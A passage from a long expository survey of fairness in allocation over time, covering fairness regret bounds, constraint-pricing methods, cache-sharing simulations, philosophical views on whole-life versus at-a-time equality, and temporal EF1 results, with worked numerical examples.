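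The totals after five periods are 2.90 and 1.60. The best fixed allocation, an even split, would have given 2.5 and 2. Using the logarithms above, the fairness regret is log(0.5 × 0.4) − log(0.58 × 0.32), or about 0.07.

### Two futures that look the same

Si Salem and colleagues prove that no policy can make fairness regret vanish unless demand is restricted in some way. This holds for every α above 0 whenever there are at least two agents. Their proof uses two futures that are identical until it is too late to react.

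The allocator chooses a number x between −1 and 1 in each period. In the first half of the horizon, the utilities are 1 + x and 2 − x, so a higher x helps agent 1 at agent 2's expense. In the second half, the choice has no effect. Either both agents get 1 in every period, or agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets nothing. The agents' average utilities over the whole horizon depend on the average x in the first half:

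| Average x in the first half | If both then get 1 | If they then get 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.25 and 1.25 | 1.75 and 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1 |
| −½ | 0.75 and 1.75 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

Both futures allow a perfectly equal result of 1.25 each, but they require different choices in the first half, when the allocator can't tell them apart. The best compromise is an average x of 0, which produces unequal results in both futures. Under Nash welfare, its regret is log(1.25²) − log(1.5), or about 0.04. This regret doesn't depend on the length of the horizon, because a longer horizon also lengthens the half in which nothing can be done.

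The paper's proof varies the length of the first phase. The regret disappears only if the phase in which the allocator has no influence becomes a negligible part of the horizon.

### Demand patterns that make learning possible

Si Salem and colleagues restore the guarantee with either of two restrictions. Both limit the difference between an agent's utility in a period and the agent's average utility over the horizon, when the allocator uses the best fixed allocation throughout.

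One restriction on the total disturbance is that the sum of the absolute differences must grow more slowly than the number of periods. Demand may still be wildly unusual at times, as when breaking news causes a spike in internet traffic, but such periods must make up a shrinking share of all periods.

The other restriction allows large, persistent swings, provided they cancel within short blocks of consecutive periods. For example, traffic may differ greatly between noon and midnight if each day is much like the next. If the blocks are equally long, their length must grow more slowly than √T. The two futures in the proof violate both restrictions, because utilities shift permanently halfway through and the differences cancel only over the entire horizon.

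How short a block has to be matters in practice. For blocks of M periods, the bound on regret includes a term of about

(M² + M log(T/M)) / T,

apart from constants. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, this is 0.01 for a weekly cycle but 13 for a yearly one. If utilities are around 1, the second figure guarantees nothing. The policy might still do well with seasonal demand, but this theorem wouldn't explain why.

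If the disturbance is small enough, fairness regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving it takes at most four times as many periods. The same rate holds on average when each period's utilities are independent draws from an unknown distribution.

No policy can improve on this rate. The proof needs only one agent, whose utility is 1 + x or 1 − x depending on a coin toss that comes after the choice of x. Every policy has an expected utility of 1 per period. With hindsight, a single x chosen to suit the more frequent outcome gains an average of about 0.8/√T per period over T periods, which is 0.08 when T is 100 and 0.008 when T is 10,000. Since no other agent shares the resource, the slow rate comes from having to learn rather than from fairness.

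A related rule called PACE also adapts to irregular demand. Liao, Gao and Kroer (2022) prove in *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* that PACE approaches a fair and efficient allocation without tuning. The result holds if an adversary occasionally disturbs demand, if demand's dependence on the past fades, or if demand in each block of periods is independent of demand in the others.

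### The price of fairness

Fair allocations often produce less total utility than the most productive ones. The price of fairness is the fraction lost:

(largest possible total − total under the fair allocation) / largest possible total.

The 6:4 rotation of the cake and the donut lowers the combined total from 8 to 7.6, a loss of 5 percent by this measure.

Si Salem and colleagues give an example in which fairness in every period sacrifices more total utility than long-term fairness. The allocator picks one number x, between 0 and some maximum, and uses it in every period. The two agents' utilities are 1 + x and 1 − x in odd periods, and both are 1 + x in even periods. Agent 1 therefore averages 1 + x. Agent 2's gains and losses cancel, so it averages 1 whatever the value of x.

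Suppose the maximum is 3. Under Nash welfare over the horizon, the best choice is x = 3, because it helps agent 1 and leaves agent 2's average unchanged. The averages are 4 and 1, and their sum of 5 is the largest possible. Applying Nash welfare to each period separately means maximizing

3 log(1 + x) + log(1 − x)

over each pair of periods, which gives x = ½. The averages are then 1.5 and 1, for a sum of 2.5. Fairness in every period costs half the total utility, while fairness over the horizon costs nothing.

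The example exaggerates the difference because it includes negative utilities, which the paper's model rules out. At x = 3, agent 2 gets −2 in every odd period and 4 in every even one. Utilities stay non-negative only if x is at most 1. At x = 1, the horizon-fair averages are 2 and 1, and the price of fairness in every period falls from 50 to 17 percent.

Even the valid version relies on agent 2 accepting nothing in one period in return for 2 in the next. If receiving nothing for a period does lasting harm, agent 2's average of 1 overstates how well off it is.

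### Tests on shared caches

Si Salem and colleagues tested their policy on simulated networks of caches, which are small stores that keep popular files close to users. Each agent owns some of the caches. When its users request a file, the agent benefits from any reduction in the cost of fetching it. Storing a file in one agent's cache can also help the others, so the agents gain from coordinating what they store.

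The simulations used a catalog of 20 files, a few of them much more popular than the rest, and usually ran for 10,000 periods. The researchers compared the horizon-fair policy with a version that pursues fairness in every period and with two standard rules for managing caches. One rule discards the file that has gone unused the longest, and the other discards the least frequently used file.

When each period contained only one request, the horizon-fair policy approached the best fixed allocation, but the per-period version did so only at α = 0. With 50 requests per period, the two performed similarly because larger batches make periods more alike. Neither standard caching rule reached an efficient allocation, so some agents could have done better without making anyone else worse off.

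In another test, agent 2 could secure some utility without cooperating, and the policy was meant to divide the gains above that level. It did so at every level tested. The per-period version worked poorly when agent 2 could do well alone, because agent 2's gain from cooperating was sometimes negative and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

The two policies differed most clearly when the popularity of agent 1's files alternated between two patterns. Agent 2's users made the same requests in shuffled order, so the agents' overall demands were identical. The horizon-fair policy gave the agents equal utilities, while the per-period version favored agent 1 by about 20 percent and was also inefficient. This is the same intermittent-demand problem, in a system where the allocator doesn't know requests in advance.

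In these networks, fairness over the horizon reduced efficiency by less than 4 percent (the "price of fairness") with two to four agents and α between 1 and 3. The loss rose with both the number of agents and α. However, all the requests were artificial, and real catalogs are far larger, which matters because the computing time for an update can grow with the square of the number of files.

### What a fixed allocation leaves out

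The best fixed allocation can be a weak benchmark. In the three-agent example where the third agent wants nothing until the last period, it scores below even the static max-min rule.

| | Totals | Product of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed allocation under Nash welfare | 3, 3, 1 | 9 |
| Static max-min rule | 4, 4, 1 | 16 |
| Hindsight allocation | 3, 3, 3 | 27 |

The static rule has negative fairness regret under Nash welfare, even though it leaves the third agent with a quarter of what the others get. It beats the best fixed allocation because it lends the third agent's idle units to the others, which a fixed allocation can't do. Low fairness regret therefore doesn't show that totals are close to equal, or close to what an allocator with foresight would have chosen.

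A fixed allocation does even worse under max-min fairness. The best fixed allocation reserves 1.8 units per period for the third agent and gives the others 0.6 each. Every agent finishes with 1.8 units, but 3.6 of the 9 units go to waste.

The static rule has an advantage here because it divides the pool after demand is known. In the caching problem, the allocator has to decide before seeing demand, and the best fixed allocation is a reasonable standard if demand is fairly stable. That standard is much less suitable for an ambulance service or a computing cluster, where the allocator can see who needs help now.

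A benchmark that changes over time is harder to match than a fixed one because it can adjust immediately to shifts that the allocator has yet to discover. Du, Muthirayan and colleagues (2024) use a changing benchmark in *Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making*, for problems in which the fairness requirement itself changes from period to period. They prove that their algorithm, LoTFair, can make the overall violation of these requirements negligible while maintaining performance over the long run.

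### Fairness limits as prices

Instead of maximizing a fairness score, an allocator can maximize something else, such as profit, and treat fairness as a limit. Chen, Günlük and colleagues (2022), in *Online Decision Making with Nonconvex Local and Convex Global Constraints*, turn such limits into prices. In each period, the allocator sees the available decisions and knows how much reward each would bring and how it would affect every agent. It then chooses the decision with the highest

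reward − Σᵢ (price for agent i × effect on agent i).

After each decision, the penalty weights rise for effects that push the long-run average outside the fairness limit and fall for effects that bring it back.

Suppose two drivers, A and B, share deliveries that arrive one at a time. Each delivery earns $2 more if A makes it. Left alone, the company would send A every time, but it wants the drivers' average workloads to differ by no more than 0.2 deliveries per period, which means a split of at most 60 to 40. With two drivers, the prices reduce to a single charge for using A. The company sends A whenever the charge is below $2. It then changes the charge by

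$1.50 × (A's deliveries this period − B's deliveries this period − 0.2).

The charge therefore rises by $1.20 when A goes and falls by $1.80 when B goes.

| Delivery | Charge for using A | Driver | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | A | $1.20 |
| 2 | $1.20 | A | $2.40 |
| 3 | $2.40 | B | $0.60 |
| 4 | $0.60 | A | $1.80 |
| 5 | $1.80 | A | $3.00 |
| 6 | $3.00 | B | $1.20 |

From delivery 7 on, the pattern of deliveries 2 to 6 repeats, with three going to A and two to B. This split is exactly at the limit, so the company gives up no more profit than fairness requires. No single delivery can be fair, because one driver does all the work, but the method only requires that a fair division would be possible if the period's tasks could be split.

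The charge also measures the violation. After any number of deliveries, it equals $1.50 times the amount by which A's lead exceeds the lead the limit allows. For example, after delivery 5, A has made four deliveries and B one. A's lead is 3 and the limit allows 1, so the excess is 2 and the charge is $3. Since the company stops using A once the charge reaches $2, neither the charge nor the excess can keep rising.

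Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the violation in general. With m fairness measures and steps that shrink over time, the total violation after T periods grows no faster than √(mT), whatever order the decisions arise in, so the average violation per period shrinks at least as fast as √(m/T). Ignoring constants, the average violation with ten measures would be at most 0.1 after 1,000 periods and 0.01 after 100,000.

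The step size determines how quickly the allocator enforces fairness. With small steps, the fairness weights stay low for a long time, so the allocator earns more reward at first but violates the limit by more. Large steps have the opposite effect. Because some violation may remain at the end, the method suits goals such as balanced workloads better than limits that the allocator must never exceed.

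Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a knapsack problem (choosing items to fit in a limited space) and on deciding which products to show customers. Neither problem involves sharing work or resources among people, so the case for using the method for that purpose rests mainly on the theorems.

### When the order of arrivals matters

Chen and colleagues compare their method's reward with that of the best schedule for the whole horizon, chosen with full knowledge of every period. This is a much stronger benchmark than a fixed allocation. The expected loss relative to it is at most of the order of √(m log m) × √T. This guarantee assumes that the periods arrive in random order. An opponent may choose the possible decisions for all T periods, but every order of those periods must be equally likely.

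The random-order assumption is weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution, which is standard in online optimization. Agrawal and Devanur (2014) explain in *Fast Algorithms for Online Stochastic Convex Programming* that independent draws are a special case of random order, so any guarantee for random order also covers them. Their method requires an estimate of how much reward an allocator would gain by loosening the limit, which can be hard to compute when decisions are indivisible. Chen and colleagues avoid this estimate but need slightly stronger assumptions about the problem.

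The driver example shows what can go wrong when the order isn't random. Suppose there are 1,000 deliveries. Using A instead of B earns the company $2 more on half of them and $20 more on the other half. The best fair schedule gives A all 500 of the $20 deliveries and 100 of the others. B makes the remaining 400, at a cost to the company of $2 each, or $800 in total.

If the deliveries come in random order, the charge settles a little above $2. A then makes nearly all the $20 deliveries, and the cost stays close to $800. But if all the $2 deliveries come first, A makes three fifths of them and is already at the limit when the $20 deliveries start. The charge then climbs to about $20, B makes nearly 200 of the $20 deliveries, and the cost rises to about $4,300. The workloads still finish close to the fairness limit, but the company has used up A's extra deliveries before the $20 ones begin.

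Real demand rarely arrives in random order, since weekends differ from weekdays and summers from winters. Chen and colleagues therefore extend their result to periods that fall into groups, and they require random order only within each group. The allocator doesn't need to know the groups. The bound on lost reward has an added term that measures how unevenly the groups are spread over the horizon.

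If weekdays and weekends form the two groups, this term grows only as √(mT), so the average loss still goes to zero. Suppose there is one delivery a day, worth $2 more if A makes it on a weekday and $20 more if A makes it on a weekend. The charge rises by only $2.40 over a weekend, which is far too little to stop A from making both deliveries, and falls again during the following week.

For a cycle of K periods with a different pattern at each step, the term grows as K√(mT). With two agents and 10,000 days, a weekly cycle gives about 1,000, or 0.1 per day before constants. A yearly cycle gives more than 50,000, or about 5 per day, more than the $2 at stake in most of these deliveries. If one group fills the first half of the horizon and another the second, the term grows faster than T, so the bound does not protect against early prices that turn out to be wrong.

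## Fairness along the way as well as at the end

Credits, online weights and priority for those who have received least all allow an unequal period if later periods make up for it. This is reasonable only if later units can make up for missing ones and the agent who received too little is still there to receive them.

### What later units cannot repair

Suppose Alice and Bob share two meals a day for two days. They can each have one meal a day, or Alice can have both meals on the first day and Bob both on the second. Each person gets two meals either way, so a measure based on total meals ranks the schedules equally. But under the second schedule, each person goes a day without eating, and an extra meal on the other day doesn't make up for that.

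The cap on useful units doesn't solve this problem. If Bob is so hungry on the second day that he asks for two meals, the formula min(a, d) counts both in full. An allocator could instead value no meals in a day at 0, one meal at 10 and two meals at 12. One meal a day then gives each person a total of 20, while taking turns gives each person 12.

Even these values imply that five days of double rations make up for a day with nothing, because each double-ration day is worth 2 more than an ordinary day. Adding utilities across periods always sets some such exchange rate. If no amount of later help could make up for a missed dose of insulin, the allocator needs a minimum that holds in every period. *Health(care) and the temporal subject* defends a similar principle for medicine, that justice requires people to have enough at each moment.

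Repayment also depends on agents staying. Suppose an agent gives up a unit today and is due to be repaid ten periods later, but has a 5 percent chance of leaving in each period. Its chance of still being there is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The allocator would have to promise 1.67 units to make the exchange even on average, and an agent that left early would still get nothing.

Agents who stay have to trust that the allocation will turn out fair. Cookson and colleagues point out that even if the allocator is confident of this, that may not be enough assurance for the agents. They can check today's division but not next year's, which is still only a plan. Teh (2026) raises the same concern about work in *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores*. A team may divide on-call duties fairly in the long run and still overburden one member in the meantime, and nobody else can take over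 duties that member has already performed.

### Whole lives or particular times

Philosophers disagree about whether shares should be equal only over a whole lifetime or also along the way. According to the complete lives view, people's shares should be equal over their whole lives, so an inequality at one moment isn't necessarily unjust. Wagland cites as an example Thomas Nagel, for whom equality concerns the quality of lives from birth to death and not particular rewards at some time.

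Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, challenges this view with a story about two equally deserving servants of God. For 40 years Job1 enjoys every blessing while Job2 lives in misery, and then they swap places for another 40. Their lives are equally good overall, but Temkin thinks God has treated them unfairly. He also thinks a caste system is unfair even if everyone periodically changes caste.

McKerlie, whose *Equality and Time* (1989) started much of this debate, describes an alternative called the simultaneous segments view. It measures the inequality between people at each time and adds up the results. For two people, the quantities to minimize are

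complete lives: | Σₜ u(1,t) − Σₜ u(2,t) |

simultaneous segments: Σₜ | u(1,t) − u(2,t) |.

If a good half of a life is worth 10 and a bad half 2, the inequality between the two Jobs is 0 by the first formula and 16 by the second. The first formula adds up each life before comparing the two, while the second compares them in each half before adding up the differences. Horizon fairness and per-period fairness differ in the same way.

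A serious weakness of the simultaneous segments view is that it doesn't compensate for past inequality. Suppose that Job1 had 10 and Job2 had 2 in the first half of their lives, and that God has 12 units to divide between them for the second half. Giving each of them 6 adds nothing to the sum of inequalities, but leaves Job1 with a life worth 16 and Job2 with one worth 8. Giving Job2 10 and Job1 2 would make both lives worth 12, but it would double the sum from 8 to 16. Under this view, someone who has been deprived for 40 years has no claim to catch up, which is a strong reason to consider whole lives too.

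McKerlie also considers a future-directed version of equality, in which the past has a different moral importance from the present and future. If the past doesn't count at all, there can later be reason to break a promise that was fair when it was made. Suppose a plan gives Alice a good year now and Bob a good year afterward. The plan is equal today, but after Alice's year only Bob's remains, and someone who looks only ahead would want to split it between them. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, notes a similar difficulty with helping whoever will be worse off from now on, since the policy's aim keeps changing.

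Kappel's main reply to Temkin and McKerlie is that their cases don't support equality at a time. God could make the two Jobs equal in the first 40 years by making Job1 miserable too, but that would help nobody. The problem seems to be Job2's suffering. Kappel explains this with the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more morally when it goes to someone who is worse off. McKerlie later agreed, in *Dimensions of Equality*, that a concern with particular times is easier to defend as priority than as equality.

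Temkin can answer that equality is only one ideal among several. He accepts that it would be wrong to let everyone die for the sake of equality, but still thinks undeserved inequality is unfair. The example of the rotating castes supports him, because members of the lower caste might live fairly comfortably and still object to their position, and that objection is hard to explain on the priority view.

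Per-period α-fairness is closer to priority for the worse off than to equality. It adds up a separate score for each agent in each period, and an agent's score doesn't depend on what the others have, whereas envy-freeness compares agents directly. An allocator using per-period α-fairness can therefore care about missed meals without caring whether someone else ate well that day.

Defenders of whole-life equality can also argue that the two kinds of equality conflict less often than they seem to. A transfer from the young to the old reduces inequality now, but appears to make the lives of today's young worse. A review of McKerlie's *Justice Between the Young and the Old* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the conflict disappears if the system stays in place, because each generation then pays when young and receives when old, so whole lives can be equal too. However, the people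 who pay first have to trust that the system will last.

Temkin thinks that comparing whole lives, comparing people at the same time (the simultaneous segments view) and comparing them at the same age are each plausible in some cases. Bidadanure likewise adds other principles to equality between whole lives, because on its own it can't explain why some inequalities between age groups are unjust. Galanis and Veneziani find that the simultaneous segments view conflicts more with other moral ideals than the alternatives do. Equality at particular times therefore seems better as a supplement to equality over whole lives than as a replacement for it.

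### Fair on each day and fair overall

Temporal fair division examines how fair an allocator can be both along the way and at the end when goods are indivisible. Cookson and colleagues study an allocator with full information about later goods, using the two standards discussed earlier for indivisible items. Under envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), any envy one agent has toward another would end if some single good were removed from the other's bundle. Under proportionality up to one good (PROP1), each of the n agents would reach its proportional share if it received one more good.

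PROP1 is weaker than EF1. If three agents divide six identical items 4, 1 and 1, the division is PROP1 because each agent with one item would reach its proportional share of 2 with one more. But it isn't EF1, because those agents would still envy the first agent if one of its four items were removed.

Each standard can apply per day (to each day's items separately), overall (to all the items at the end), or up to each day (to everything handed out so far, at the end of every day). Suppose one item arrives each day for four days, and two agents, A and B, value all four items equally. If the items go to A, A, B and B in that order, the allocation is EF1 per day and overall, but not up to day 2, when A has two items and B has none. The order A, B, A, B is EF1 on all three time scales.

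The table shows which pairs of guarantees an allocator can always achieve.

| | EF1 per day and up to each day | EF1 per day and overall |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | yes | yes |
| Agents who all rank the goods in the same order | open | yes |
| The same goods every day | open | open, but PROP1 overall is possible |
| No restrictions | no | open, but PROP1 overall is possible |

The proof for two agents starts by splitting each day's goods into two bundles. The allocator pairs each agent's favorite good with its second favorite, its third with its fourth, and so on, and draws a line between the goods in each pair. Every good has at most one line from each agent, so any closed loop alternates between the two agents' lines and contains an even number of goods. The allocator can therefore put the two goods in every pair into different bundles.

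Each color now contains one of each agent's top two goods, one of its next two, and so on. Whichever bundle an agent gets, it values the best good in that bundle at least as much as the second best in the other, the second best at least as much as the other's third best, and so on down the list. Removing the best good from the other bundle would therefore eliminate any envy.

The allocator then decides who gets which color. If the agents prefer different colors, each gets their favorite. If they prefer the same color, it goes to whoever envies the other. That agent's envy shrinks, and the other agent, who was ahead, now envies the first by at most one good.

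This can still leave both agents envious. Suppose they prefer the same bundle on each of two days, by these amounts:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Day 2 | 4 | 1 |

If Alice gets the better bundle on day 1 and Bob gets it on day 2, Alice ends up 3 behind Bob by her own values (1 − 4 = −3), and Bob ends up 2 behind Alice by his (−3 + 1 = −2). Because each envies the other, the allocator reverses every assignment since the last time nobody was envious, which puts Alice 3 ahead by her own values and Bob 2 ahead by his. The allocator can do this because it makes all these calculations before day 1. An allocator who learned the values one day at a time would already have given Alice the wrong bundle on day 1.

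Cookson and colleagues also show that the allocator could promise little more. Suppose it has only the agents' rankings of the goods, and the goal is an allocation that is EF1 for all values that fit those rankings. Two agents both rank the goods g1, g2, g3, g4 from best to worst. Goods g1 and g4 arrive on day 1, g3 on day 2 and g2 on day 3.

On day 1, the goods must go to different agents, say g1 to Alice and g4 to Bob. On day 2, g3 must go to Bob, since otherwise Alice would have the best two of the three goods so far and Bob would have only g4, which might be almost worthless. If Alice then gets g2, she has the best two goods, and Bob's two might be almost worthless. If Bob gets g2, he has three goods that might each be worth nearly as much as Alice's one. So no allocation is fair for every set of values.

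When values are known, maintaining EF1 becomes difficult only with three or more agents who value goods differently. If all agents agree on the value of each good and goods arrive one at a time, the allocator can give each new good to whoever has the least so far. Nobody envied that agent before the good arrived, so removing it eliminates any envy toward them. This no longer works when values differ, because the agents may disagree about who has the least. Teh cites a case from He and co-authors with three agents and 23 goods in which no allocation stays EF1 after every arrival, even with complete foresight.

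### Small envy instead of almost none

Chores are even harder to allocate fairly than goods. EF1 for chores means that no agent would envy another if it could drop one of its own chores. In an example from Teh, three chores arrive in order. They cost the first agent 3, 1 and 3, and the second agent 1, 3 and 3. If the first agent does the first chore and the second agent does the second, giving the third to either agent violates EF1. Whoever does it still has a cost of 3 after dropping one chore, while the other agent's chore would cost it only 1. Swapping who does the first two chores avoids the problem.

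Such a plan always exists for two agents, but Teh proves that it may not exist for three or more, even under a much looser standard. This standard lets an agent's remaining cost be up to α times the cost it sees in another agent's bundle. For any α, there is a case with three agents and nine chores in which no allocation meets the standard after every arrival. A planner can still find an allocation whose α is close to the best possible for the given chores, and can do so in reasonable time if the number of agents is fixed.

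*Two Fish with One Net* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2026) gets a much better result for goods by limiting the amount of envy instead. If no good is worth more than 1 to anyone, there is always an allocation in which envy never exceeds a constant times the number of agents, however many goods arrive. An allocator without foresight can't match this, because an opponent who adapts to its choices can make envy grow with the square root of the number of goods.

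With two agents, Alice and Bob, the proof keeps a running total for each agent. It adds each agent's value for a good to that agent's total if the good goes to Alice, and subtracts it if the good goes to Bob. A theorem from discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly a collection can be split, guarantees a way to assign the goods that keeps both totals within fixed limits at every step.

The same method partly answers the open question in the last row of the table. There is always an allocation that is fair both per day and overall if agents may ignore a number of goods proportional to n, instead of one. This may be good enough for a few agents, but it guarantees very little on any single day when the group is large and there are few goods a day.

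### When the same items return

If the same items return every day, the allocator can split them into the red and blue bundles described above and have the two agents swap bundles each day. Cookson and colleagues show that each day's allocation is then EF1, as is the cumulative allocation up to each day. After every even number of days, both agents have received the same items, so neither envies the other.

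With more agents, the allocator can let them pick items in turn on the first day and in reverse order on the second, which gives EF1 after both days. It isn't known whether this can continue over a longer run, but according to *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Choi and Li have shown that EF1 can hold throughout if the allocator may hold items back for up to n/2 rounds.

Igarashi and colleagues look for exact fairness at the end. Even proportionality may be impossible unless the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of agents, which lets each agent receive every bundle equally often. For example, if two agents share the same items over three rounds, one of them gets the most valuable item at most once. If that item is worth more in a single round than all the other items are over the three rounds, that agent gets less than half the total value.

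Efficiency adds another obstacle. Suppose each of three rounds has one small chore and one big chore to divide among three agents. The small chore costs everyone 1. The big one costs the first two agents 3 but the third agent only 1. The only envy-free schedule has everyone do each chore once, for costs of 4, 4 and 2. If the first agent traded its big chore for the third agent's small one, the first agent's cost would fall to 2 and the third's would stay at 2. But the second agent would still be at 4 and would envy the first.

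With two agents and an even number of rounds, an envy-free and efficient schedule always exists. If there are exactly two rounds, the schedule can also be EF1 in each round. Over more rounds, the agents may have to accept a slightly weaker standard in each round or give up efficiency. An allocator that can choose the number of rounds can make the whole schedule envy-free and efficient for any number of agents. When all the items are goods or all are chores, it can also make every round PROP1. This approach suits a household that can decide how long its rota should be, but not one that might break up at any time.

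### Fairness over a window

An allocator can also require fairness over a window of w periods, such as a week or a month. With w = 1 this is per-period fairness, and with w = T it is horizon fairness. According to Si Salem and colleagues, Altman and co-authors studied α-fairness on different time scales, in a stationary setting where the allocator knows the utilities before it chooses. Unlike discounting, a window gives full weight to every period inside it and none to those outside.

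In the earlier three-agent example, the third agent wants nothing until period 3. The allocator could apply max-min fairness to what agents have received in the last w periods, including the current one.

| Window | Units in period 3 | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 |
| 2 periods | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| 3 periods | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

A longer window brings the totals closer together, but gives the first two agents less on the day when everyone needs the resource. The window should be short enough that agents can wait without lasting harm, and long enough to cover the usual ups and downs in their demand. For processor time, several weeks might meet both requirements. For food, there may be no suitable window, because people can't wait a month for demand to fall. In that case, it is better to guarantee a fixed minimum each day and apply longer-run fairness to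 whatever remains.

It also matters whether windows overlap. If each agent must get a turn in every calendar week, an agent could get a turn on Monday and not again until Sunday of the following week, with 12 days in between. If the rule applies to every run of seven days, the gap can be at most six days.

The result of Manurangsi and Suksompong also covers windows, because the envy that builds up during a window is the difference between the balance at its end and the balance just before it began. If every running balance stays within some limit, the envy over a window of any length is at most twice that limit. They also show that an allocation can be fair within every day, every week and every month at once, if agents may ignore a number of goods proportional to n times the number of time scales.

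### When nobody knows the end date

If the allocation might stop at any time, it must be fair up to each day to guarantee that it ends fairly. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) applies this standard where everyone gets exactly one item a day, and *Fairness in Repeated Matching* (2025) also checks fairness after every round.

Balan, Richards and Luke limit the worst-case loss when the allocator does not know when the sequence will end. Igarashi and colleagues describe them as judging a sequence of allocations by each agent's average utility. Over a long run, these averages depend on how often the allocator uses each allocation, not on their order. The allocator can therefore choose the proportions for long-run fairness, then order the allocations so that stopping early does little damage.

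The 6:4 rotation of the cake and the donut shows how much the order can matter. Whenever Alice gets it, she gains 0.2 on Bob, and whenever Bob gets it, he gains 0.3 on Alice. If Alice has her six donuts first, she is 1.2 ahead after round 6, with a total of 3 to Bob's 1.8. If they follow the order Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob, Alice and then repeat it, the gap behaves very differently:

| Round | Who gets the donut | Alice's lead |
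|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.2 |
| 2 | Bob | −0.1 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.1 |
| 4 | Bob | −0.2 |
| 5 | Alice | 0 |

The gap never exceeds 0.2, no matter when the rounds stop. No order can guarantee a smaller gap, because the first round alone creates a gap of at least 0.2. Both schedules contain the same ten allocations, so using this order doesn't change the final totals.

The allocator can reorder turns here only because Alice and Bob want the same things in every round. When demand is intermittent, it can't move an agent's turn to a day when that agent has no use for it. It can return lent capacity sooner by giving the agent priority at its next request, but if the pool closes before then, the agent gets nothing back.
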